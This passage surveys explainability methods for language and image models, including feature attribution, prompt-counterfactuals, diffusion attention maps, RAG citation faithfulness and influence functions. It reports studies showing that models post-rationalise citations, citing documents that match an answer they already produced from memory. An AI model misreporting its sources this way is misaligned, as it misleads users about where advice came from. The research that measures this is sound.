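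Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) propose a framework called TAXAL in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*. Its cognitive dimension is how well people understand an explanation, its functional dimension is how they use it in practice, and its causal dimension is how faithfully the explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Designers start by identifying who needs the explanation. In the paper's medical example, a patient gets reasons in plain language, while a doctor also gets counterfactuals, which show how the system's diagnosis would change if the facts were different.

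The paper rates six groups of techniques on each dimension. LIME and SHAP get "high" on the causal dimension, although according to an appendix they often lack faithfulness in large models. Chain of thought gets "medium", although two other tables list its causal tracing as weak. No technique gets "low" on any dimension. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues admit that their mapping rests on qualitative judgement, and the ratings are best read as informed opinion. The three dimensions are more useful as a checklist, since a designer can ask whether people understand an explanation, what they will do with it and whether it is true to the model.

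### One answer, five explanations

The table applies these schemes to the five explanations of the heartburn reply. Each explanation covers a single question and answer, and none lets the woman ask a follow-up. The citation column is based on the assumption that the chatbot retrieved the page before it answered.

| | Prompt heatmap | Citation | Chain of thought | Internal concept | Confidence score |
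|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | "Three weeks" shaded darkest | A link to a health service page | "Three weeks is long, so a doctor should check" | "Persistent symptom" was active | "90% confident" |
| Output scope | One property, here the advice | One claim | Whatever the text covers | One property | One property, correctness |
| Modality | Visual | Text | Text | Text label | Number |
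| Content | Static | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic if the tool selects concepts | Static |
| Foundational source | Model | Prompt, partly training data | Prompt, partly training data | Model | Model |
| Access | Black-box for a rough version | Black-box | Black-box, if the company shows it | White-box | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers |
| Explainer | Separate tool | Model or search software | The model itself | Separate tool | Either |
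| Post-hoc or built-in | Post-hoc | Disputed | Disputed | Post-hoc | Depends on how it is calculated |
| Approach to transparency | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation | Uncertainty |
| Highest TAXAL ratings | Functional, causal | Not rated | Cognitive, functional | Not rated | Not rated |

The row on access may matter most in practice, but the row on post-hoc and built-in explanations is the hardest to fill in.

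### After training, or after the answer?

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) takes the narrow, traditional view that only models with a simple, transparent structure have built-in explanations, which rules out every large language model. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use a broader definition but apply it inconsistently. In a table they call chain of thought "partially inherent", but in an appendix they call it inherent. They classify justifications that a user requests from a model as post-hoc.

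Much of the disagreement arises because "post-hoc" can mean after training or after the answer. Separating the two gives four cases:

| | Explanation comes before the answer | Explanation comes after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the model to give it | A model trained to write out its reasoning first | A model trained to add a reason to every answer |
| Someone adds it to a finished model | An instruction to think step by step, or a retrieved page | A heatmap, or a reply to "Why did you say that?" |

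Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction based on whether a model explains before it predicts, predicts before it explains, or does both jointly. They put chain of thought in the explain-then-predict group.

The order matters because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Write x for the prompt, t for the reasoning text and y for the answer. If the reasoning comes first, the probability of getting both is

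P(t, y | x) = P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

and if the answer comes first, it is

P(y, t | x) = P(y | x) × P(t | x, y)

In the first case, the answer depends on a probability that includes t, so the reasoning can influence it. In the second, the model writes its reasons after the answer, so they cannot have caused it.

Reasoning that comes before an answer may still not influence it. Suppose the chatbot recommends a doctor with a probability of 0.9 whether its reasoning reads "three weeks is a long time" or "this is almost certainly harmless". The reasoning then makes no difference to the recommendation.

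*CRAFT* (2026), a paper about AI in mobile phone networks, calls reasoning that comes before an answer "pre-hoc". Its method keeps reasoning only if the right answer can be recovered from the reasoning and the input together. This test alone could pass reasoning that had no influence on the answer, because the input might be enough to recover the answer.

Retrieval is ambiguous for a different reason. The search software works with a trained model and doesn't change its parameters, which suggests that retrieval is post-hoc. But the retrieved page enters the prompt before the model writes anything, so it can shape the answer. If the software instead finds a suitable page and attaches the link after the model has finished writing, the citation is post-hoc in both senses.

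*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classes most work that examines the inside of a model as post-hoc. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, may detect a concept that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into separate features, reproduces that activity only approximately. Researchers can partly overcome these problems by changing an internal component and measuring how the output changes.

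A post-hoc experiment of this kind can be better evidence of a cause than reasoning the model wrote before its answer. A buyer who insists on built-in explanations because they sound more trustworthy could therefore get the weaker evidence.

### What an explanation looks like and how someone made it

Schneider concedes that the common categories of explanation are defined by different criteria. "Feature attribution" describes the form of an explanation, a relevance score for each part of the input, while "mechanistic interpretability" describes what researchers study (neurons and their connections) and how they study it. He keeps both names because readers know them.

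This can mislead people who see only the finished explanation. Three heatmaps of the woman's message could all shade "three weeks" darkest. An engineer might make the first by deleting words and measuring how the probability of the advice changes. The second might come from gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. The third might come from asking the chatbot to mark the important words. All three are feature attributions and look the same, but the third is also a self-explanation, produced without measuring what affected the advice.

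Written explanations have the same problem. Schneider cites work in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in the older model GPT-2 respond to. The descriptions read much like a chatbot's account of its own answer, but GPT-4 based them on records of when the neurons were active.

Atakishiyev and colleagues separate local explanations from mechanistic interpretability. This division also combines two questions, how much an explanation covers ("local") and where researchers look ("mechanistic"). A finding that the concept "persistent symptom" helped produce one woman's reply would be both local and mechanistic.

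### Methods and needs

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* summarises an older scheme that sorts explanations by scope, approach, presentation format and goal. The goal is the user's question, such as "why", "why not" or "what if". Schneider's dimensions cover the first three but not the goal, so they can describe a heatmap in detail but not its purpose.

The same heatmap can serve several goals. A programmer might use it to learn to write better prompts, as participants in the 2022 workshops hoped to. An auditor might use it to check whether a patient's age or sex affected the advice. It would be less useful to the woman, who wants to know whether three weeks of heartburn is a good reason to see a doctor.

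Liao and Vaughan argue that designers should identify a person's goal first and judge any form of transparency by whether it serves that goal. Their examples include acting on an output, contesting a decision, improving a model and complying with regulations. TAXAL and the Jyväskylä review sort people by role instead, which is simpler but less precise. Within five minutes, the woman might want to decide whether to book an appointment, check whether the cited page supports the advice, and find out whether a man of seventy would get the same reply. She is an end-user throughout, but the citation would help only with the first two goals.

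## Can an output be traced to the words of the prompt?

Researchers first developed feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP for classifiers. A classifier turns each input into a score, so they can alter one feature and measure how much the score changes.

### How attribution works for a classifier

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to sort patients' messages by urgency, and it gives these scores to four versions of the woman's message:

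| Version | Urgency |
|---|---|
| Full message | 0.8 |
| Without "for three weeks" | 0.3 |
| Without "heartburn" | 0.2 |
| Without either | 0.1 |

Deleting "heartburn" lowers the score by 0.6, and deleting "for three weeks" lowers it by 0.5. These drops add up to 1.1, but the two phrases together raise the score by only 0.7. Adding the drops counts part of the effect twice, because each phrase raises the score more when the other is present.

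SHAP deals with this by using Shapley values from game theory. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) defines a Shapley value as a contributor's expected marginal contribution over subsets of the others. "Heartburn" adds 0.2 to a message that has neither phrase and 0.6 to a message that already has "for three weeks", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The value for "for three weeks" is 0.3, and the two now add up to 0.7. Exact values require a score for every combination of features, and 30 words have more than a billion combinations, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

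LIME makes many altered copies of the input, gets a score for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A feature's attribution is its coefficient in the formula. With equal weights, the best-fitting formula for the four scores above is 0.4 for "heartburn" plus 0.3 for "for three weeks". That predicts 0.7 for the full message instead of 0.8, because a linear formula can't represent two phrases that strengthen each other.

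### What breaks when the output is text

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives four reasons why one kind of classifier explanation doesn't transfer directly to generative systems, and most of them also apply to LIME and SHAP. A generative system outputs a whole document rather than a single score. Most classifier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but "heartburn after ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen after heartburn" mean different things. Someone has to decide what, if anything, replaces a deleted word. The same prompt can also produce a different reply each time, so a changed reply may have nothing to do with the deletion.

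One way to get a score is to measure how much less likely the original reply becomes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, uses

D = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X without S)

where y is the reply, X is the full input and S is the part removed. If the probability of "see a doctor" falls from 0.432 to 0.108 without "three weeks", then D is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that applies LIME, a version of SHAP and plain deletion to a chosen output in a similar spirit.

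Tracing a reply to the prompt this way requires token probabilities. Like some confidence scores, it also has the weakness of measuring one wording of the advice rather than the advice itself. Splitting the reply into single words doesn't solve the problem, because attribution scores for different output words are not directly comparable, according to a finding cited in *Usable XAI* (2024).

Investigators with black-box access can compare whole replies instead. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) alters parts of the input, queries the model again and scores each part by how much the output changes. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) applies a similar method to objects in a picture, measuring the similarity between the old and new replies. However, a similarity score combines every difference, so if deleting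 "three weeks" made the chatbot chattier but left its advice unchanged, the phrase would still look important.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining one property of the output at a time. Their method looks for a small part of the prompt without which the property would become much less common:

1. Choose a property, such as toxicity, and a classifier that detects it in the output.
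2. Run the prompt several times and summarise the classifier's results, for example as the share of toxic outputs.
3. Set a threshold. If the original prompt's score does not exceed it, there is nothing to explain.
4. Replace one word with underscores, run the altered prompt the same number of times and score the outputs. Repeat for every word.
5. If masking a word brings the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation.
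6. Try pairs and then larger sets of the remaining words, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.

The last step keeps each explanation minimal. The unit can also be a sentence or a whole document, and the summary can be an average or the frequency of extreme results. In one illustration, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Their average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" from the prompt made the average positive, though many of the stories were still negative. The explanation therefore applies to the distribution of stories and does not show why any one story was negative.

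For the heartburn chatbot, suppose that 14 of 20 replies recommend a doctor, and that only 3 of 20 do so when the word "weeks" is masked. The share falls from 70% to 15%, a drop of 55 percentage points. The standard error of that drop is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13

so a rough 95% interval runs from 30 to 80 points. Masking "weeks" almost certainly has an effect, but 20 runs measure its size poorly.

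Searching through many words can also produce false explanations. If the true share is 70% and no word matters, a batch of 10 runs will still give a count below 5 about 5% of the time. A search through 30 words would then find one or two false explanations on average. Testing each candidate again with fresh runs would remove most of them, but the published algorithm doesn't include this step.

The number of generations required is also a problem. Testing each word of a 30-word prompt 20 times takes 600 generations. Testing all 435 pairs takes another 8,700, and testing all sets of three would take another 81,200. Goethals and colleagues stop the search after five explanations or 60 seconds, and suggest searching long prompts by section first, then by sentence and word. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also looks for words that act in combination, and uses a probabilistic search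 to avoid trying every set.

### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues tested their method on two small open-weight models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines, which the model continues as articles | Text openings, some known to draw toxic continuations | Long story prompts |
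| Score | Share of articles classified as right-leaning | Share of outputs classified as toxic | Average negative sentiment |
| Part masked | Words | Words | Sentences |
| Runs per test | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5 in 10 | 5 in 100 | 0 |
| Explanations per prompt (LLaMA, OLMo) | 3.06, 4.77 | 5.00, 4.43 | 2.47, 2.40 |
| Parts per explanation (LLaMA, OLMo) | 1.12, 1.04 | 1.08, 1.15 | 2.16, 2.22 |

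For the political study, the researchers chose headlines whose continuations mostly leaned right, and they describe the choice of right over left as arbitrary. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model produced right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced LLaMA's count to 3, and masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's to 0.

The researchers then collected the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts, and looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. OLMo produced right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time from the 100 headlines with the most of these words, against 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). This shows that the words predict the leaning, but headlines containing "Netanyahu" also differ from random headlines in subject. In a second test, the researchers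 replaced the 20 words in the same headlines with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", and the share of right-leaning articles fell to 31.4% (p < 0.001). This is better evidence that the words affect the leaning, though a third set with synonyms for 20 other words would have shown how much of the drop comes from rewording in general.

The sentiment study included a comparison of this kind. OLMo's stories had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. The score fell to 0.28 when the researchers paraphrased the sentences named in the explanations, and to 0.31 when they paraphrased randomly chosen sentences. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing anything at all. The random choice included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, which would narrow the gap somewhat. The researchers report no significance test for the 0.03 difference between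 the two scores.

Toxic output was rare. OLMo's rate was 0.6% on the sample of 1,000 prompts, although one prompt led LLaMA to produce toxic text in 27 of 100 runs. To test whether explanations could help red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, the researchers had a language model write new prompts around five random words. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0% of the time when the words came from explanations and 2.3% of the time when they came from anywhere in the most troublesome prompts. The researchers give no significance test for this difference either.

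If a model leans one way whatever the prompt says, the search finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is informative, because it suggests the cause lies in the system rather than the wording. For example, if the heartburn chatbot recommended a doctor whatever the woman wrote, an empty result would be correct.

### gSMILE

The gSMILE method adapts LIME to generative models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes it for text, and Zeinab Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, extends it to models that edit images based on written instructions. The method leaves out different words of the prompt, generates an output each time, and measures how far each output is from the original. For text, the distance reflects how far the words of one output would have to move in meaning to become the other. For images,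 the method compares numerical summaries made by a separate vision model.

Each altered prompt then gets a weight

w = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

where δ is its distance in meaning from the original prompt and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A weighted linear formula links the missing words to the changes in output, as in LIME, and its coefficients colour the heatmap. The method needs only black-box access.

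Dehghani tested gSMILE on models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. He measured "accuracy" by marking the important words of ten prompts in advance and checking whether gSMILE ranked them above the others. For "Could you please make this rainy?", the marked words are "make" and "rainy". The ranking scores were 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This tests plausibility, because it compares the heatmap with what a person expects to matter, not with what changed the output.

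The formula's fit to the model's behaviour is closer to a measure of faithfulness. For "What is the meaning of life?" and OpenAI's model, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in output distance with 32 altered prompts, but only 43% with 256. For LLaMA the figure fell from 71% to 24%. A formula with a coefficient for each of six words can fit 32 results fairly easily, so the lower figures are probably more realistic. If so, a heatmap of separate word scores leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, even for a six-word prompt.

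Another test added three asterisks to the end of each prompt and compared the attributions before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was 0.62 for OpenAI's model and about 0.45 for the other two. If three asterisks can change a heatmap this much, small differences in shading are weak evidence that one word influenced the output more than another.

The results for image editing were better in some respects. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the word "snowing" had the most influence, and the formula accounted for 72% of the variation for the editing model InstructPix2Pix. It accounted for 13% for another model, which edited images poorly.

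### Unnatural prompts and mistaken classifiers

Masking or deleting words in a prompt produces text a user would not write. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that such perturbation methods tend to create inputs outside the range of a model's training data. The output may then change because the text is malformed rather than because a particular word is missing.

When masking almost any word removes a behaviour, the underscores that replace the word may be causing much of the change, and the case studies contain signs of this. For the headline about Trump and RFK, masking the word "to" cut OLMo's right-leaning articles from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10. In the toxicity study, LLaMA reached the limit of five explanations on every prompt, and most explanations were single words. In one example, masking "Under" at the start of a sentence reduced toxic outputs from 9 in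 100 to none.

Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with a different kind of mask, but that mask also leaves a gap in the sentence. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* describes a way for users to choose replacements that keep the prompt natural. *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the input instead of deleting words, and reports better faithfulness than existing methods across three tasks and six models. Synonyms are the simplest option for someone with black-box access, and the political study suggests they work. A replacement with a different meaning, such as "since this morning" for "for three weeks", also makes clear what the original words are being compared with, whereas a blank leaves the comparison unspecified.

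The classifier that scores the output can also be wrong. Random errors mostly make effects look smaller. If a classifier detects 90% of the replies that recommend a doctor and wrongly flags 10% of the others, true shares of 75% and 6% will look like 70% and 15%. Errors linked to particular words are worse because they can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. A political classifier might label an article right-leaning simply because it contains "Netanyahu". Replacing the name in the headline would then change the label, even if the slant of the article stayed the same.

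Goethals and colleagues assume that a good enough classifier exists, and they treat the generator and the classifier as one system. This suits a company that uses the same classifier to block outputs and wants to know why they are blocked. Anyone studying the slant itself would need people to check a sample of the classifier's labels for both the original and the altered prompts.

### From words to regions of an image

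With image generators, users may also want to know which part of the picture a word affected. In pilot experiments for *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that even minor changes to the input gave significantly different images, which makes it hard to isolate a word's effect by deleting it. They used the model's attention instead, which requires white-box access.

In the image generator Stable Diffusion, a component called cross-attention passes information from the prompt to each patch of the image. At every step, a patch receives

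a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where vₖ is a list of numbers that carries information from word k, and aₖ is the weight that the patch gives to that word. The weights for a patch add up to 1. Many units called attention heads calculate their own weights in parallel. DAAM enlarges all these maps to the size of the image and adds them up over every head, layer and step, which gives one heatmap per word.

Tang and colleagues checked whether the map for a noun covered the object. They outlined objects by hand in generated images, then divided the area shared by map and object by the total area the two cover. For example, a map and an object of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 80/120, or 67%. For common objects in images from realistic prompts, DAAM scored up to 65%, while a map covering the whole image scored 20%. In a second study, people rated maps for nouns, verbs, adjectives and other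 words. Average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. Tang and colleagues claim only that this second study shows the maps are plausible.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, average the attention maps of only the heads most relevant to a concept. On 100 generated pictures of animals, they raised the best score from 75% to 78%. This gain is fragile, because they chose the number of heads, 30, on the same pictures, and with 20 heads the method did worse than DAAM. In a diagnostic example, the model was asked for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, and it drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The heads for animals highlighted the animal and the heads for electronics highlighted the computer mouse, so the maps could show that the model had used both meanings of the word.

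Newer generators such as Flux process the prompt and the image together in one network. For these generators, *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) adds extra words, such as "sky", that can take in information from the image but can't pass any back. It then compares each patch of the image with each added word to map where that word applies. On 4,276 photographs, these maps scored 71%, against 65% for DAAM on an older generator and 60% for Flux's ordinary attention maps. On photographs with several kinds of object, *ConceptAttention* scored 51%, DAAM 11% and Flux's ordinary maps 27%.

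### Does attention show cause?

These tests measure whether a map finds an object, not whether the word put it there. *ConceptAttention* makes the difference clear because the words it adds are designed not to affect the image. A user who never typed "sky" can still get a good map of the sky. The map shows where the model drew it, but not whether anything in the prompt caused it.

Maps of the actual prompt words are also uncertain evidence. They show the weight aₖ but not the content vₖ. In addition, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, mixes information between words before the image model receives those numbers. *Follow the Flow* (2025) masked individual tokens after this stage and found that an item's meaning is often contained in one or two of them. In 11% of cases, information flowed between separate items in the prompt, which could distort their meaning.

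The encoder adds a marker at the end of each prompt, and this marker absorbs information about the whole text. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports an experiment that replaced this marker with the one from another prompt. The image then showed the other prompt's object instead of a chair, but the map for "chair" followed that object's outline. Anyone who saw only the map might have concluded that "chair" had produced the object.

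Still, attention does affect the image. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editing technique that modifies the attention maps to preserve an image's layout while the text changes, which works only if the maps influence where things go. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) added concepts to the prompt partway through generation. When the timing made success likely, the concept's attention map was often clearer and more concentrated, though this finding comes from comparing examples by eye.

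Maps are more convincing when an experiment supports them. Tang and colleagues generated an image from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and found that the map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. They then fixed the layout and changed only the adjective. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden".

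## Can an output be traced to its sources or training data?

The chatbot's reply about heartburn cites a page from a public health service. People could make three different claims about where the advice came from:

- The page supports the advice. Anyone can check this by reading the page.
- The model used the page. Checking this takes an experiment, such as changing the page and running the model again.
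- A document in the training data shaped the model so that it gives this advice. Checking this takes access to the training data and, strictly, training the model again without the document.

The page can support the advice even if the model never used the page. The model could have answered from what it learned in training and linked to a page that happened to agree.

### How a citation gets into an answer

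Retrieval-augmented generation puts documents into the prompt before the model answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, built a typical system from Wikipedia and Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. It works in five steps:

1. Software cuts Wikipedia into passages of about 100 tokens, adds the page title to each and builds an index.
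2. When a question arrives, a keyword search called BM25 finds 30 passages. It favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words.
3. A second model ranks the 30 passages again, and the software keeps the best five.
4. The software puts the five passages and the question into the prompt.
5. Command R+ predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

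The model generates citation markers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so Wallat and colleagues classify these citations as a kind of self-explanation. Systems that search for a supporting document only after writing the answer cannot produce faithful citations.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement. For example, a chatbot might state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that supports this. If the model produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. Readers can't detect this because a faithful citation would look the same.

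To test for it, they took short phrases from Command R+'s answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to a document that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. A phrase with no facts around it is a poor reason to cite a document. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but this figure is a share of altered documents and doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

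Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that used the same documents without the planted words. The control mattered most for documents that the answer already cited for some other statement. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer without the planted words and 79–90% of them with the planted words, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

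When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a document that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved to that document for 9–15% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

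They conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. However, the test measures how easily four planted words can move a citation, not how often citations are unfaithful. A citation that doesn't move could still be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from memory and cited the right article. The planted words were also in the prompt before the model gave its second answer, so they may have influenced it.

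Changing a fact in the cited page would be a more direct test. Suppose the health service's page says to see a doctor after three weeks of heartburn, and an engineer changes this to three months. A model that relies on the page should change its advice or stop citing the page. If it gives the same advice with the same citation, the advice probably did not come from the page. Deleting the page would be less informative, because a model that had used it could still give the same answer from memory.

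Rewarding a model for correct final answers during training doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way. The agents' citation faithfulness rates were all within five percentage points of the original model's, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same passages, so the result may not hold when agents do their own searching.

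### How often the cited page supports the answer

Most published measurements concern correctness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026), one of the larger tests, evaluated 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence with its link and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the facts in the sentence. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

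When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

The scoring may account for some of these failures. A link at the end of a passage counted as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, so a link that supported only the last sentence would fail on the others. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. All of these models now have newer versions, which may do better or worse.

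Other measurements vary widely:

- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines in August 2025, and 31–79% for "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write a report.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real use of the search tool Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.
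- *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the cited pages supported 30–46% of the claims in agents' answers. Many other claims had support only in search results that the agent had retrieved but never cited.

Human judges also found serious sourcing problems in a third of the more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news that they evaluated for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. The judges were journalists from 22 public broadcasters, who did the work in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study.

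These studies used different systems, questions and scoring rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But they show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Even a page that supports the claim can be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. Whether links help people judge answers depends partly on whether people open them.

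### Influence functions

If the chatbot answered from memory, the source of its advice is somewhere in the training data. The direct way to measure one training document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible, since testing every document would take a training run for each. Influence functions instead use a single trained model to estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

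Training looks for parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a lower loss means a more probable text. For a training example z and a reply y, let g(z) and g(y) be the gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how each loss changes when each parameter changes a little. The Hessian, H, is a table that records how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Giving z a small extra weight ε shifts the parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ g(z), so the log probability of the reply rises by about

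ε × g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Suppose a toy model has two parameters and 100 training examples. The reply's gradient is (2, 1). The loss has a curvature of 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Two of the training examples score as follows:

| | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (4, 0) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 / 8 = 1 |
| Example B | (0, 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 / 1 = 3 |

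Extra weight on A hardly moves the first parameter, because the high curvature means that the loss over the whole training set rises steeply when that parameter changes. Without the Hessian, which accounts for this, A would look more important than B. Counting B twice gives it an extra weight of 1/100, which raises the log probability of the reply by 0.03. That would take the probability of "see a doctor" from 0.432 to about 0.445.

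The Hessian also makes the method very computationally demanding. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, and the formula uses its inverse. The method also requires a gradient for every training example to be scored.

Researchers therefore use approximations. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied one called EK-FAC to large language models for the first time and saw signs that the scores reflected surface features of the text more than its meaning. Later methods include TrackStar, which compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how those gradients vary together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes other methods that follow the model through its training or train many models on random subsets of the data.

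Even an exact calculation would rest on doubtful assumptions. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. It also measures the effect of one example at a time. If a thousand websites contain the advice to see a doctor about lasting heartburn, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer, even though the model learned the advice from them collectively.

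### Tests by retraining

The best check is to remove data, retrain the model and see what it no longer learns. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small GPT-2-type models. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences that contained it and another without them. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

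The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the property, for the best of three methods. The figures come from models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Sentences like "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Matching pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% |
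| Facts, in a model trained on a general collection of texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

The methods had to search about five million sentences, so their results for facts are far better than chance, but they are still poor for anyone who wants to know where a model learned a particular fact. A plain keyword search did worse on facts but found the pronoun sentences perfectly.

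Some of the other sentences in the top ten were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences that one method found for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. The method also ranked fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the way they rescaled the scores.

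The retraining also suggests that many facts have no identifiable source, since removing the obvious sources often did not remove the fact. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered well. The model trained without the supporting sentences failed on 261 of these but got about 400 right. However, the filter may have missed some mentions, and the test was multiple choice, so the model could sometimes guess from general patterns.

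Larger models may behave differently, but there are other reasons for caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in several recent studies of language models, influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that suits their claim. This would matter, for example, in a dispute over whether a company owes an author money.

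### Finding the same words in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, offers a simpler kind of tracing for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for exact matches with its reply:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any that lie inside a longer match.
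2. Keep the stretches that are long or contain rare words. The tool multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, at most one for every 20 tokens of the reply (rounded up).
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
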